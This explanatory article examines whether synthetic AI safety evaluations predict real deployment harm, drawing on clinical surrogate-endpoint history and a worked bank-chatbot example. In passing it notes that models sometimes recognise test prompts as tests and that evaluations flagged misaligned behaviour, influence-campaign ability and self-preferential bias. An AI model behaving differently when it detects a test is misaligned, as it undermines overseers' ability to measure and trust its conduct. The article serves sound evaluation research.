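# Validating synthetic evaluation sets as surrogates for real deployment

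## What it means for a test to replace real-world evidence

A surrogate is a measurement that stands in for an outcome that is slower, more expensive or more dangerous to observe. Drug trials often use surrogates, such as blood pressure instead of strokes or tumour size instead of survival. Developers of AI systems make a similar substitution when they judge a model's safety on a synthetic evaluation set, meaning test cases that a model generated, software simulated or researchers rebuilt from past records. The deployment outcome is the real-world result that the test replaces, such as the rate of harmful answers to actual users. This substitution saves time and can spare people harm, but it can also lead people to a confident wrong conclusion, as in a well-documented case from cardiology.

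### The arrhythmia trial

In the 1980s, cardiologists knew that heart attack survivors whose hearts produced many extra, badly timed beats had an unusually high risk of sudden death. Some drugs suppressed the extra beats, so doctors wrote hundreds of thousands of prescriptions for them, according to the US National Institutes of Health's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018), by Mike Lauer, then a deputy director there. Many doctors thought a trial would be unethical because it seemed obvious to them that the drugs worked.

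The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) went ahead anyway. Its investigators recruited heart attack survivors who had at least six premature beats an hour and few or no symptoms. Each patient first tried one or more of three drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine), and only those whose arrhythmia a drug suppressed went on to the main comparison. By the end of March 1989, that group included 1,727 of the 2,309 recruits. The investigators then randomly assigned these patients to receive either the active drug or a placebo. Randomisation makes two groups alike on average, even in respects that nobody measured, so a difference in deaths too large to be explained by chance is evidence that the drug caused it.

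Every patient in the comparison had already shown the desired change in the surrogate. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) records that, over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide died (7.7 percent), against 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0 percent). The relative risk, the ratio of the two death rates, was 2.5, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 4.5, the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. The drugs were meant to prevent deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests, but there were 33 of these events among patients on the drugs and 9 among those on placebo. The investigators stopped both drugs. Journal Watch (1991) gives the final tally as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. Moricizine continued into a second trial, which also ended early. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*,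 a report on both trials, cites excess cardiac deaths in the first two weeks and little prospect of a long-term benefit.

The extra beats were a marker of risk, since patients with fewer of them died less often. The error was to conclude that removing the beats with this drug would reduce deaths.

*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review of the evidence on one of the CAST drugs, argues that doctors wrongly extended the trial's finding from heart attack survivors to patients with quite different heart conditions, for whom no direct data existed. A finding that a surrogate is valid or invalid applies only to particular treatments in particular patients. *Study Designs and Statistical Analyses for Biomarker Research* requires researchers to name the clinical endpoint, the class of intervention and the population whenever they use the concept of a surrogate.

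### The same terms for an AI system

*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) defines a surrogate endpoint as something that a trial records in place of the patient's own survival, symptoms or ability to function, and that researchers expect to predict the effects of treatment on benefit or harm. A surrogate therefore has to predict what a treatment will change, which is harder than predicting which patients will do badly. Estimates of the share of trials with a surrogate as the primary outcome range from 20 to 78 percent, depending on the field and the definition. Surrogates make trials shorter and smaller, so these trials also collect less information about harms.

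A developer might fine-tune a bank's customer-support chatbot, training it further on chosen examples, so that it stops giving risky advice such as telling customers to read out a passcode. Fine-tuning is the intervention, a deliberate change to the system that corresponds to the drug. The deployment outcome is the share of real conversations that contain a harmful answer. The surrogate is the same share in conversations that another model wrote, as counted by a judge (a model or classifier that labels outputs as safe or unsafe).

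Suppose the judge flags 4.0 percent of 2,000 generated conversations before the fine-tuning and 2.5 percent of another 2,000 afterwards. The eval effect is the change in the test score, here a fall of 1.5 percentage points. Suppose the rate of harmful answers among real customers also rises from 0.30 to 0.40 percent. The deployment effect is that rise of 0.10 percentage points. The developer has improved the test result but made the product worse, and could not tell this from the test results alone.

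Both effects are estimates. The standard error measures how far an estimate would typically fall from the true value across repeated samples. For a rate p in n independent conversations, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). For the difference between two separate samples, it is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. A 95 percent confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors either side of the estimate. The eval effect above has a standard error of 0.56 points, so a fall of 1.5 points is unlikely to be due to chance. The deployment effect is much harder to measure precisely because harm is rare in real traffic. With 2,000 real conversations per version, its standard error would be about 0.19 points, nearly twice the effect. To reduce that to 0.03, the developer would need about 100,000 conversations per version and would have to split real customers at random between the old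 bot and the new one in an A/B test.

### Three kinds of synthetic evaluation set

In the simplest kind of synthetic test, a researcher describes a behaviour, a model writes a few hundred prompts that might provoke it, and the system under test answers each one. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of safety evaluation methods, describes model-written tests as a possible way to keep up as the number of properties to check grows. The prompts reflect the tendencies of the model that wrote them. When different models wrote political prompts in *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5's prompts were largely neutral, while Grok 4 wrote more prompts with a Democratic slant than any other model.

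Bloom, an open-source tool from the AI developer Anthropic, mostly builds the second kind of set, in which software simulates users or whole environments. One model reads a description of the behaviour and invents scenarios. An agent then plays the user over several turns and makes up the results of any tools that the system under test calls. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and the main result is the share that scores 7 or more. Because the agent tries to bring the behaviour out and stops once it succeeds, that share doesn't estimate how often the behaviour would occur with ordinary users. Simulated people may also respond differently from real ones. This was a problem when Anthropic tested whether a version of its model Mythos 5.1 could run influence campaigns. The score fell within the range that the company associates with one of its risk thresholds, but it classed the result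 as inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated and because the test appeared to have hit its ceiling.

Replay, the third kind, starts from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take de-identified ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. The user never reacts to that reply, so the method covers a single turn. Release documents already include simulations of deployment. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported one with more than 54,000 internal tasks for its coding agent, Codex. Astra drew about half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as another model, Sol.

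Developers work this way for reasons beyond cost and sample size. When Anthropic announced Bloom, it noted that hand-built tests take a long time to develop and then go out of date, because test items leak into the training data of later models or the models become too capable for them. With Bloom, suites for four behaviours took a few days to build. Privacy also usually prevents laboratories from sharing user conversations, so outside evaluators, as OpenAI acknowledges, generally have no access to evidence from real use. And if a developer measures harmful answers only after release, customers will already have received them.

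Williams and colleagues weigh these advantages against three weaknesses of the usual pre-release mix of synthetic, handwritten and deliberately difficult prompts. The prompts may cover too few of the uses that cause trouble, they are unrepresentative of what people type, and models sometimes recognise them as tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which limited internal use of a long-running model revealed failures that the company's existing pre-deployment tests had missed, after which the company paused access.

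### Four claims about a test

Developers who say they have validated a test may mean any of four things. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, a paper from the streaming company Spotify, Schultzberg (2026) distinguishes them by the unit of comparison.

| Claim | Unit of comparison | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|---|
| The judge agrees with people | One output | Human labels on a sample of the same outputs |
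| The test ranks models as people do | One model | Test scores and human assessments for a range of models |
| Surrogate and outcome go together within one trial | One patient, user or conversation | Both measurements on each individual |
| Effects on the test predict effects in use | One intervention | Eval effect and deployment effect for many past changes |

Much of this evidence is correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that expresses how closely two quantities rise and fall together. Its square, R-squared, is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line prediction from the other explains. A correlation of 0.5 therefore leaves three quarters of the variation unexplained.

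That a judge model agrees with people is the easiest claim to check. Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 Bloom transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. The rank correlation with the human scores ranged from 0.23 for the weakest judge to 0.86 for the best, Claude Opus 4.1. Forty transcripts is a small sample, and the researchers had refined the judge's instructions partly on the failures of the models that came out best. Still, 0.86 is decent evidence that the best judge scores transcripts much as the researchers do. It doesn't show whether any real user would produce such a transcript, and the researchers acknowledge that they generally do not know how often a behaviour occurs in the models they test. In the bank's case, the judge could label all 4,000 generated conversations correctly and the developer would still have shipped a worse chatbot.

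Evidence about rankings looks closer to what a developer wants. Bloom ranked four Claude models for self-preferential bias, the tendency of a model to favour itself when making a choice, in the same order as an earlier Anthropic evaluation. But neither test used human assessments or real-world outcomes, and with only 24 possible orders for four models, the two could have agreed by chance. Ranking more models and comparing the results with human assessments would help, but even then a test that ranks whole models correctly could miss, or get backwards, the effect of one round of fine-tuning on one system, because whole models differ in size, training data and much else.

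Medical researchers learned to separate the remaining two claims, and breast cancer provides a clear example. Some patients receive drugs before surgery, and if the tissue removed in surgery then shows no remaining invasive cancer, oncologists call this a pathological complete response. Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, discuss a pooled analysis of 12 randomised trials with 11,955 patients. Patients with a complete response had relapses and other such events at less than half the rate of the rest (a hazard ratio of 0.44). Statisticians call this an individual-level association, and they can find it in any series of patients, randomised or not. The Prentice criteria are stricter and require the surrogate to account for the whole effect of the treatment.

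Yet across the same 12 trials, a treatment's effect on the response rate explained almost none of the variation in its effect on event-free survival (R-squared 0.03, confidence interval 0 to 0.25). This is the trial-level association, and estimating it takes many trials because each supplies only one pair of effects. Critics objected that 12 trials were few, that the treatments differed widely and that the patients had several molecular types of cancer. Some concluded that the individual-level association should suffice. Buyse and colleagues reply that, whatever the faults of the pooled analysis, it cannot suffice, because an association among patients is no evidence about what changing the surrogate will do. They contrast this case with disease-free survival after surgery for HER2-positive breast cancer, where the association was strong both among patients and across trials. The R-squared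 for effects on overall survival was 0.85, although the analysis left out one outlying trial.

For an AI system, the individual-level association between test result and outcome often cannot be measured. A generated conversation has no customer who later loses money or calls back to complain, so there is no unit for which both the test result and the outcome can be recorded, as Schultzberg observes. Replaying real conversations does not solve this, because the original customer never saw the new reply.

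Fortunately, a release decision does not depend on it. The bank's developer knows the eval effect of the fine-tuning and has to judge the deployment effect, and only the fourth claim connects them. The same was true in CAST, where the extra beats did identify the patients at risk and the drugs did suppress them, but the patients on the drugs died more often. A developer cannot establish the fourth claim from one earlier release that went well, because a single pair of effects does not show whether the relationship is stable or accidental. Establishing the claim takes a record of comparable changes (an intervention class) with both effects measured for each.

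Some decisions depend on how often a model misbehaves, not on how much that rate has changed since the last model. A developer might refuse to release any model that gives a harmful answer more than once in 10,000 conversations, regardless of its predecessor's rate. Williams and colleagues designed replay with this use in mind, and they take the rate of misbehaviour in the simulated conversations as a direct forecast of the rate after release. No customer has used the new model yet, so the forecast's credibility also depends on earlier releases for which someone recorded the predicted rate and then measured the real one.

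## Testing whether the surrogate carries the whole effect of a change

In *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, the biostatistician Ross Prentice (1989) defined a surrogate as a measurement for which a test of "the treatment has no effect on the surrogate" is also a valid test of "the treatment has no effect on the outcome". He based this definition on what a trial has to settle, which is whether the treatment affects the outcome at all. His definition was stricter than that of most colleagues who published alongside him, who required a measurement that correlates well with the outcome and has a plausible biological link to it.

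The definition concerns only whether an effect exists. Prentice considered also requiring information about the effect's size, but thought that would be much harder to apply. He also tied each surrogate to the treatments being compared. For example, blood pressure might stand in for heart disease in a trial comparing two blood-pressure drugs, but probably not in one comparing two cholesterol drugs.

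### The conditions in symbols

Let Z stand for the treatment, S for the surrogate and Y for the outcome. For the bank's chatbot, Z = 0 is the old version and Z = 1 the fine-tuned one. Prentice's central condition, in the form that Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, gave it for outcomes that either happen or don't, is

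P(Y = 1 | S, Z) = P(Y = 1 | S).

Statisticians write this condition as Y ⟂ Z | S, meaning that the outcome Y is independent of the treatment Z given the surrogate S. Among cases with the same surrogate value, the risk of the outcome is the same under either treatment.

To see why this matters, split the overall risk by surrogate value:

P(Y = 1 | Z) = Σₛ P(Y = 1 | S = s, Z) × P(S = s | Z).

The first factor is the risk at each surrogate value, and the second is how common that value is. Under the central condition, the first factor does not depend on Z, so the treatment can change the overall risk only by changing how common each surrogate value is. A treatment that does not change the surrogate therefore cannot change the outcome.

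The reverse inference, from a change in the surrogate to a change in the outcome, also requires that the surrogate predict the outcome and that the changes in the surrogate not cancel out in their effect on average risk. Prentice expected the second condition to be harmless to assume in most cases, but still wanted researchers to justify it.

Researchers who apply the criteria usually check the four that *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* lists.

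| Condition | In symbols | For the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| The treatment affects the outcome | P(Y \| Z) ≠ P(Y) | Fine-tuning changes the rate of harm |
| The treatment affects the surrogate | P(S \| Z) ≠ P(S) | Fine-tuning changes the rate of flags |
| The surrogate predicts the outcome | P(Y \| S) ≠ P(Y) | Harm is more common in flagged cases |
| The surrogate accounts for the whole effect | P(Y \| S, Z) = P(Y \| S) | At a given flag status, both versions carry the same risk |

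### The flagged conversations

Suppose the bank could pair every real conversation with a simulated twin, in which a model plays the same customer with the same problem and talks to the same version of the chatbot. A judge flags the twin as unsafe (S = 1) or doesn't (S = 0), and the bank later learns whether the real customer was harmed (Y = 1). With the old version, the judge flags 10 percent of twins. The real customer is harmed in 20 percent of flagged cases and 1 percent of unflagged ones, so the overall harm rate is 0.10 × 20 + 0.90 × 1 = 2.9 percent. Fine-tuning then lowers the flag rate to 5 percent.

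| Version | Flag rate | Harm if flagged | Harm if unflagged | Overall harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 10% | 20% | 1% | 2.9% |
| Fine-tuned, central condition holds | 5% | 20% | 1% | 1.95% |
| Fine-tuned, central condition fails | 5% | 20% | 3% | 3.85% |

If the condition holds, the bank can calculate the benefit from the flags alone. Five percent of conversations move from a group with a 20 percent risk to one with a 1 percent risk, which lowers overall harm by 0.05 × 19 = 0.95 percentage points.

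In the last row, the fine-tuning has a second effect that the judge doesn't detect. Perhaps the chatbot has stopped asking for passcodes, which the judge looks for, and has also stopped warning customers about fraudulent payments, which it doesn't look for. Harm among unflagged cases rises by 2 points, and they make up 95 percent of the total, so this adds 1.9 points and swamps the gain. The test result is identical in both scenarios. Even a rise from 1 to 2 percent among unflagged cases would have cancelled the whole benefit. Flagged conversations are still far more dangerous than unflagged ones in the last row, so a check of whether flags predict harm would find nothing wrong. (This is an instance of the surrogate paradox.)

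Changing the judge's threshold might help, but choosing a good one can be hard, as Prentice's own example of breast cancer screening suggests. He considered "advanced cancer at diagnosis" as a surrogate for death from breast cancer. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that women outside it run almost no risk of dying from the disease, yet narrow enough that women inside it run the same risk whether or not screening found the tumour. Broadening the definition helps meet the first requirement but makes the second harder to meet. The same problem arises in defining "unsafe" for a judge. A broad definition catches more of the harm but groups mild failures with serious ones, and the new version may change the proportion of each.

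### The proportion of the effect explained

Few surrogates could be expected to carry the whole effect, so Freedman and colleagues proposed estimating how much of it they carry. An analyst fits two regression models to the same trial. The first estimates the effect of treatment on the outcome, β. The second adds the surrogate as a predictor and estimates the effect that remains, β_S. The proportion explained is

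PE = 1 − β_S / β.

If nothing remains after adjustment, PE is 1. If the adjustment makes no difference, it is 0.

Freedman and colleagues tried this on a trial of cholestyramine, a cholesterol-lowering drug, in 3,806 middle-aged men. Heart attacks or coronary deaths occurred in 8.8 percent of the placebo group and 6.9 percent of the drug group. The log odds ratio for the drug's effect was −0.261. Adjusting for cholesterol levels at one year shrank it to −0.131, so cholesterol appeared to explain half of the benefit. But the 95 percent confidence interval for that proportion ran from 0.07 to 5.91, too wide to be of much use.

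The estimated proportion is unreliable because it involves dividing by the unadjusted effect, which was only about twice its standard error. The data were therefore compatible with a true effect close to zero, and dividing by a number close to zero can give almost anything. Freedman and colleagues concluded that the unadjusted effect should be at least four times its standard error. Even then, for a surrogate that truly explains the whole effect, they calculated a 92 percent chance of showing that it explains at least half and only a 25 percent chance of showing that it explains at least three quarters. These figures assume a correlation of 0.9 between the adjusted and unadjusted estimates. Few AI developers will have effects that clear. Even with 100,000 real conversations per version, the bank's earlier deployment effect of 0.10 percentage points would be slightly less than four times its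 standard error.

PE isn't a true proportion either, because the remaining effect can point the other way or exceed the total. *Assessing surrogate heterogeneity in real world data using meta-learners* uses a version that replaces the regression coefficients with plain differences in outcome and averages the remaining effect over the control group's surrogate values. Applied to the flagged conversations, it behaves badly as soon as fine-tuning affects the unflagged cases:

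| Harm in unflagged cases after fine-tuning | Total effect (points) | Remaining effect (points) | PE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.95 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.5% | −0.475 | +0.45 | 1.95 |
| 2% | 0 | +0.9 | undefined |
| 3% | +0.95 | +1.8 | −0.89 |

A developer who saw only the 1.95 might think the surrogate was excellent. Values above 1 also occur in real trials. *A Surrogate Measure for Time-Varying Biomarkers in Randomized Clinical Trials* estimated a generalised form of the measure for viral load in an HIV treatment trial and obtained 0.18 in the second quarter after randomisation and 1.12 in the sixth.

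The answer also depends on the scale. In an example from Freedman and colleagues, the same two estimates yield 0.50 with log odds and 0.73 with excess odds, and they admit that the choice between scales is often arbitrary.

### What a passed test leaves open

The fourth condition requires an effect to be exactly zero, which no finite amount of data can show. Researchers usually report instead that the remaining effect was not statistically significant. Wang, Sandrock and colleagues (2011) did this in *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, using a trial of natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, to test whether relapses in the first year could serve as a surrogate for worsening disability over two years. Among 856 patients, the drug cut the risk of worsening (hazard ratio 0.61, P = 0.001). After adjustment for relapses, the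 hazard ratio was 0.91 and no longer significant (P = 0.55), and the proportion explained was 0.80. They concluded that the surrogate satisfied all four criteria.

That P value implies a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.67 to 1.24 for the remaining hazard ratio. The data are therefore consistent with a drug that, apart from its effect on relapses, lowers the risk of worsening by a third, and also with one that raises it by about a quarter. Wang and colleagues themselves mention glatiramer acetate, which reduced relapses but did not demonstrably slow disability over two years.

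This test is also easier to pass with a small study, since the less data a researcher has, the less likely a remaining effect is to reach significance. Suppose the bank collected 1,000 paired conversations per version and harm among unflagged cases doubled from 1 to 2 percent, enough to cancel the benefit. The standard error of that difference would be about 0.56 percentage points, so the bank would fail to detect the doubling more than half the time. A more defensible test would set the largest tolerable remaining effect in advance and require a confidence interval that excludes anything larger.

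The second problem arises when the surrogate and the outcome share causes, and more data would not solve it. Randomisation makes the two treatment groups comparable, but the surrogate comes after treatment, so patients who end up with the same surrogate value under different treatments may not be comparable. *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects* (2020) lists three assumptions that together guarantee the central condition: the treatment has no direct effect on the outcome, no unmeasured factor influences both treatment and outcome, and no unmeasured factor influences both surrogate and outcome. Randomisation guarantees only the second of these.

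Extending the bank's example shows the damage. Suppose there are 2,000 conversations, of which 400 are hard (for example, a confused customer is in the middle of a scam) and 1,600 are easy. Only hard conversations produce flags or harm. The risk of harm in a hard conversation is 20 percent if it is flagged and 9 percent if it is not, both before and after fine-tuning, so fine-tuning can affect harm only through the flags.

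- **Old version:** the judge flags 200 hard cases. The unflagged group has 200 hard and 1,600 easy cases, with 18 harms among 1,800, or 1.0 percent.
- **Fine-tuned version:** the judge flags 100 hard cases. The unflagged group has 300 hard and 1,600 easy cases, with 27 harms among 1,900, or 1.4 percent.

Harm in the unflagged group rose only because the fine-tuning moved 100 hard cases into it. An analyst would wrongly conclude that the fine-tuning does damage by a route the surrogate doesn't capture. With other numbers, the same kind of shift could hide a real direct effect and let a bad surrogate pass the test.

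The obvious remedy is to condition on difficulty as well. *Causal Effect Estimation Under Uncertain Statistical Surrogacy* (2026) uses this form of the condition, Y ⟂ Z | X, S, where X stands for characteristics recorded before treatment. Conditioning on X helps only if the recorded characteristics include the ones that matter.

Another response is to stop conditioning on the observed surrogate. As *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) recounts, the statisticians Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin objected that Prentice's criterion can hold even when a treatment changes people's outcomes without changing their surrogate values. Their alternative, principal surrogacy, groups people by the surrogate values they would have under each treatment. *Incorporating baseline covariates to validate surrogate endpoints with a constant biomarker* (2021) explains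 that researchers can treat this pair of values as fixed before treatment, which avoids the distortion. In medicine, researchers can observe only one of the two values for each patient. A developer can observe both, because the same simulated customer can talk to both versions of the chatbot, several times if the replies vary. But each real customer still talks to only one version, so half of the outcomes remain unknown.

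A surrogate that carries the whole effect can still fail the test. Callegaro and Tibaldi (2019), in *Assessing correlates of protection in vaccine trials*, simulated vaccine trials in which the immune response carried the entire effect. When the vaccine was about 96 percent effective, a standard logistic regression wrongly found a remaining effect in 34 percent of the simulated trials, compared with the 5 percent that the significance level allows. The model assumed the wrong shape for the curve relating immune response to risk, and the treatment term compensated for the poor fit. Adding a squared term reduced the rate of false findings to 4 percent. Noisy measurement can also make a good surrogate fail. Freedman and colleagues point out that one cholesterol reading is a poor measure of a man's usual level, so adjusting for it removes too little of the treatment effect even if cholesterol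 explains all of it. One sampled reply is a similarly noisy measure of a chatbot's usual behavior.

### What researchers still use the criteria for

Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about his own concept. He cited a large prevention trial in which the groups differed in blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol, but deaths from heart disease did not differ as expected. He thought that data alone would rarely justify the central condition and that researchers would also need an argument from mechanism. The 2024 guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* calls the criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

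The most defensible use of the criteria is to reject bad surrogates. MacCormick, Czanner and Faragher (2015) make this point in *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, while arguing that the criteria can never validate a good one. In the bank's example, 1,000 pairs per version would usually be enough to reveal a rise in unflagged harm from 1 to 3 percent. Vaccine researchers still use the criteria, and Callegaro and Tibaldi defend the practice, arguing that the method is simple, familiar and closely related to many later measures. It also needs only one trial, which matters where no others exist.

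Bujkiewicz, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process*, regard a single trial as insufficient for validation, but they found a use for the Prentice analysis in models that combine many trials. These models require the correlation between the estimated effects on the surrogate and the outcome within each trial. Published results from a Prentice analysis can supply that correlation when the patient records aren't shared.

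### Why ordinary offline tests have nothing to check

The bank's simulated twins gave each case both a flag and an outcome. An ordinary offline test doesn't link the two through a shared unit, which Schultzberg looks for. It leaves the bank with a flag rate for test outputs and a separate harm rate for real users.

The central condition concerns the risk of harm in flagged and unflagged cases, which cannot be determined from the overall flag rate and the overall harm rate alone. Suppose the bank knows that the fine-tuned chatbot draws flags in 5 percent of test conversations and harms 1.95 percent of real customers. Those figures are consistent with a 20 percent risk in flagged cases and 1 percent in the rest, but they are equally consistent with a 1.95 percent risk in both groups, which would make the flag worthless. Collecting data on more test prompts or more customers would make both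 totals more precise but would not show which possibility is correct. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026), which evaluates conversational AI, also distinguishes between a score computed before anyone uses the system and an early outcome seen in exposed users. It checks its scores against the effects in later A/B tests.

Some designs do create a shared unit. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, consider language models that stand in for the human participants in an experiment. The language model receives a real participant's characteristics and the version that person saw, so its simulated response can be paired with the human one. The researchers then fit a second model that predicts the human response from the simulated one and the participant's characteristics, but not the version. If Prentice's condition holds,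 this model's prediction errors on fresh data should average zero for each version. An average clearly different from zero refutes the condition, provided the prediction model fits well. An average near zero doesn't confirm it, and Persson and colleagues warn that the condition can hold for past treatments and fail for a new one.

Even perfect pairs might not predict the effect of the next change, because they describe changes the developer has already made. Schultzberg proves this with an artificial set of interventions. Each raises the surrogate by 1 or 2 units and changes the outcome by +1 or −1, with the sign chosen independently. Within every intervention the surrogate carries the whole effect, so all of Prentice's conditions hold. But the link between surrogate and outcome is positive in some interventions and negative in others, so the size of the next eval effect does not predict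 whether the outcome will improve. In a second construction, every intervention moves surrogate and outcome by exactly the same amount, while independent noise affects the two measurements in each individual. The noisy surrogate fails Prentice's central condition in every intervention, yet the average effect on the surrogate perfectly predicts the effect on the outcome.

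## Testing whether effects on the test predict effects in use

A Prentice analysis examines one treatment at a time. Predicting the effect of the next treatment is a different task. In the late 1990s, statisticians began to approach it through meta-analysis, which pools results from many trials. Michael Daniels and Michael Hughes published a Bayesian version in 1997. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues developed a non-Bayesian one in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments* (2000).

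Weir and Taylor (2022) compare two approaches in *Informed decision-making*, their review of these methods. A researcher in Prentice's tradition combines a treatment's effect on the surrogate with knowledge of how the surrogate affects the outcome. A researcher using meta-analysis examines how effects on the surrogate and the outcome were related in past trials, and uses that relationship to predict the effect on the outcome in the next trial.

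### Two levels and two R-squareds

The first level of the model describes patients. With Z, S and Y as in the Prentice criteria, for patient j in trial i,

S_ij = μ_Si + α_i Z_ij + ε_Sij

Y_ij = μ_Yi + β_i Z_ij + ε_Yij.

The μ terms are the averages in the control group. The treatment's effect on the surrogate in trial i is α_i, and its effect on the outcome is β_i. The ε terms are the amounts by which a patient differs from the average for their trial and treatment. The squared correlation between the two ε terms is the individual-level R-squared. It is high if patients who do unusually well on the surrogate, compared with others on the same treatment, also do unusually well on the outcome.

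The second level describes trials:

β_i = γ₀ + γ₁ α_i + u_i.

The trial-level R-squared is the share of the variation in β_i that α_i explains. Suppose five trials improved the surrogate by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 units and the outcome by 2, 1, 4, 3 and 5. The correlation is 0.8, so the trial-level R-squared is 0.64.

Bujkiewicz and colleagues explain how the two founding papers differ. Buyse's group modelled the results in each arm of a trial, while Daniels and Hughes modelled only the differences between arms. Both approaches use estimates of α_i and β_i rather than the true values, and in a clinical trial both estimates come from the same patients. If the treatment group happens to include unusually healthy people, the treatment will look good on both measurements. The model therefore has to include the correlation between the two errors within each trial. Otherwise, the analyst would mistake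 correlated errors for evidence of surrogacy.

Fitting everything in one joint model proved computationally demanding, so researchers often estimate the effects in each trial first and then relate them in a second step. But Sofeu and Rondeau (2020), in *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints*, report that the standard two-step software often doesn't converge on an answer for outcomes such as survival time, particularly when it has to adjust for estimation error.

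A good way to check the finished model is to hide one trial's outcome result, predict it from that trial's surrogate result and the data from all the other trials, and see whether the real result falls inside the predicted range. Bujkiewicz and colleagues repeat this for each trial in turn. The analyst is then in much the same position as a developer before a release, who knows the effect on the test but not yet the effect in use.

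Nobody has found an obvious R-squared above which a surrogate is good enough, although Germany's health technology assessment institute, IQWiG, uses fixed cut-offs. Sofeu and Rondeau report the objection that, at any value below 1, some uncertainty about a new treatment's effect on the outcome would remain even if researchers knew its effect on the surrogate exactly. If they measured the outcome directly, they could always make the estimate more precise by running a larger trial.

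### Breast cancer across patients and across trials

The pooled breast cancer analysis with a trial-level R-squared of 0.03 shows how much patient-level and trial-level associations can differ. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set up an international working group to carry it out, and Cortazar, Zhang and colleagues (2014) reported the results in *Pathological complete response and long-term clinical benefit in breast cancer*. They looked for trials published between 1990 and August 2011 in which at least 200 patients had chemotherapy before surgery, with a median follow-up of at least three years. Investigators from the twelve qualifying trials supplied individual patient records.

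The researchers first compared patients whose cancer had disappeared with all the others, regardless of treatment. They tried three definitions of a complete response and chose the absence of invasive cancer from both the breast and the lymph nodes, which 18 percent of patients achieved. For these patients, the hazard ratio for progression, relapse or death was 0.48 (95 percent confidence interval 0.43 to 0.54). The strictest definition, which also excludes early cancer confined to the milk ducts, gave the ratio of 0.44 that Buyse, Saad and colleagues quote. For death alone, the ratio was 0.36. The association remained after adjustment for age, tumour stage and other characteristics, and it was stronger in some aggressive cancers. In triple-negative breast cancer, which lacks the three usual drug targets, the hazard ratio for death was 0.16.

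For the trial-level analysis, the researchers could use only randomised comparisons, because a treatment effect can't be estimated without a control group. They also excluded 802 patients who had received an additional drug after surgery, since they could not have separated its effect from that of the earlier treatment. This left 9,440 patients but only ten comparisons. For each comparison, they calculated an odds ratio for complete response and a hazard ratio for survival. They then fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these ratios, giving larger comparisons more weight and adjusting for estimation error.

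| Outcome | Hazard ratio, complete response against none | Trial-level R-squared (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Event-free survival | 0.48 | 0.03 (0.00 to 0.25) |
| Overall survival | 0.36 | 0.24 (0.00 to 0.70) |

The interval for event-free survival rules out a strong relationship, at least for the treatments in these trials, but the interval for overall survival rules out very little. Separate analyses by tumour type also found no correlation.

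Cortazar and colleagues, like critics of their analysis, think that the mixture of tumour types might have obscured a real relationship. They also note that most trials compared one chemotherapy regimen with another, so response rates generally differed by only 1 to 11 percentage points. A rough calculation shows how little a difference of that size could change the event rate. If 40 percent of patients without a complete response have a relapse or other event within five years, a hazard ratio of 0.48 implies that about 22 percent of patients with a complete response do. If a drug raises the response rate by 5 points, and every additional responder gets the full benefit, the overall event rate falls by 0.05 × 18 = 0.9 points. In a trial with 500 patients per arm, the standard error of the difference in event rates would be about 3 points.

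The main exception was the NOAH trial, which added trastuzumab, a drug that targets the HER2 protein, to chemotherapy. The complete response rate was 35 percent with trastuzumab and 15 percent without it, and event-free survival at five years was 13 percentage points higher with trastuzumab. But patients in the trastuzumab group also took the drug after surgery, so some of the survival gain may have been unrelated to the earlier response. The ASCO Post describes another meta-analysis, which included studies of drugs against HER2 and found a trial-level R-squared of 0.63 for event-free survival and 0.29 for overall survival. Complete response may well be a better surrogate for some classes of drug than for others.

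### How regulators have used the endpoint

The FDA still allows complete response to support accelerated approval, an early approval that requires further study. Its guidance for drug companies, *Pathological Complete Response in Neoadjuvant Treatment of High-Risk Early-Stage Breast Cancer* (2020), acknowledges that the pooled analysis found no correlation across trials. The law requires the surrogate to be "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit". The FDA argues that patients with a complete response do so much better that a drug that markedly increases the response rate could plausibly improve survival too. It considers this less likely for a modest increase.

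The company should run a randomised trial in patients who remain at high risk despite the best available treatment, and a confirmatory trial should already be under way at the time of approval. The first drug approved by this route had other evidence to support it. It had lengthened survival in patients whose cancer had spread, several thousand of those patients had provided safety data, and its confirmatory trial had finished recruiting. That trial later succeeded, and the FDA granted regular approval.

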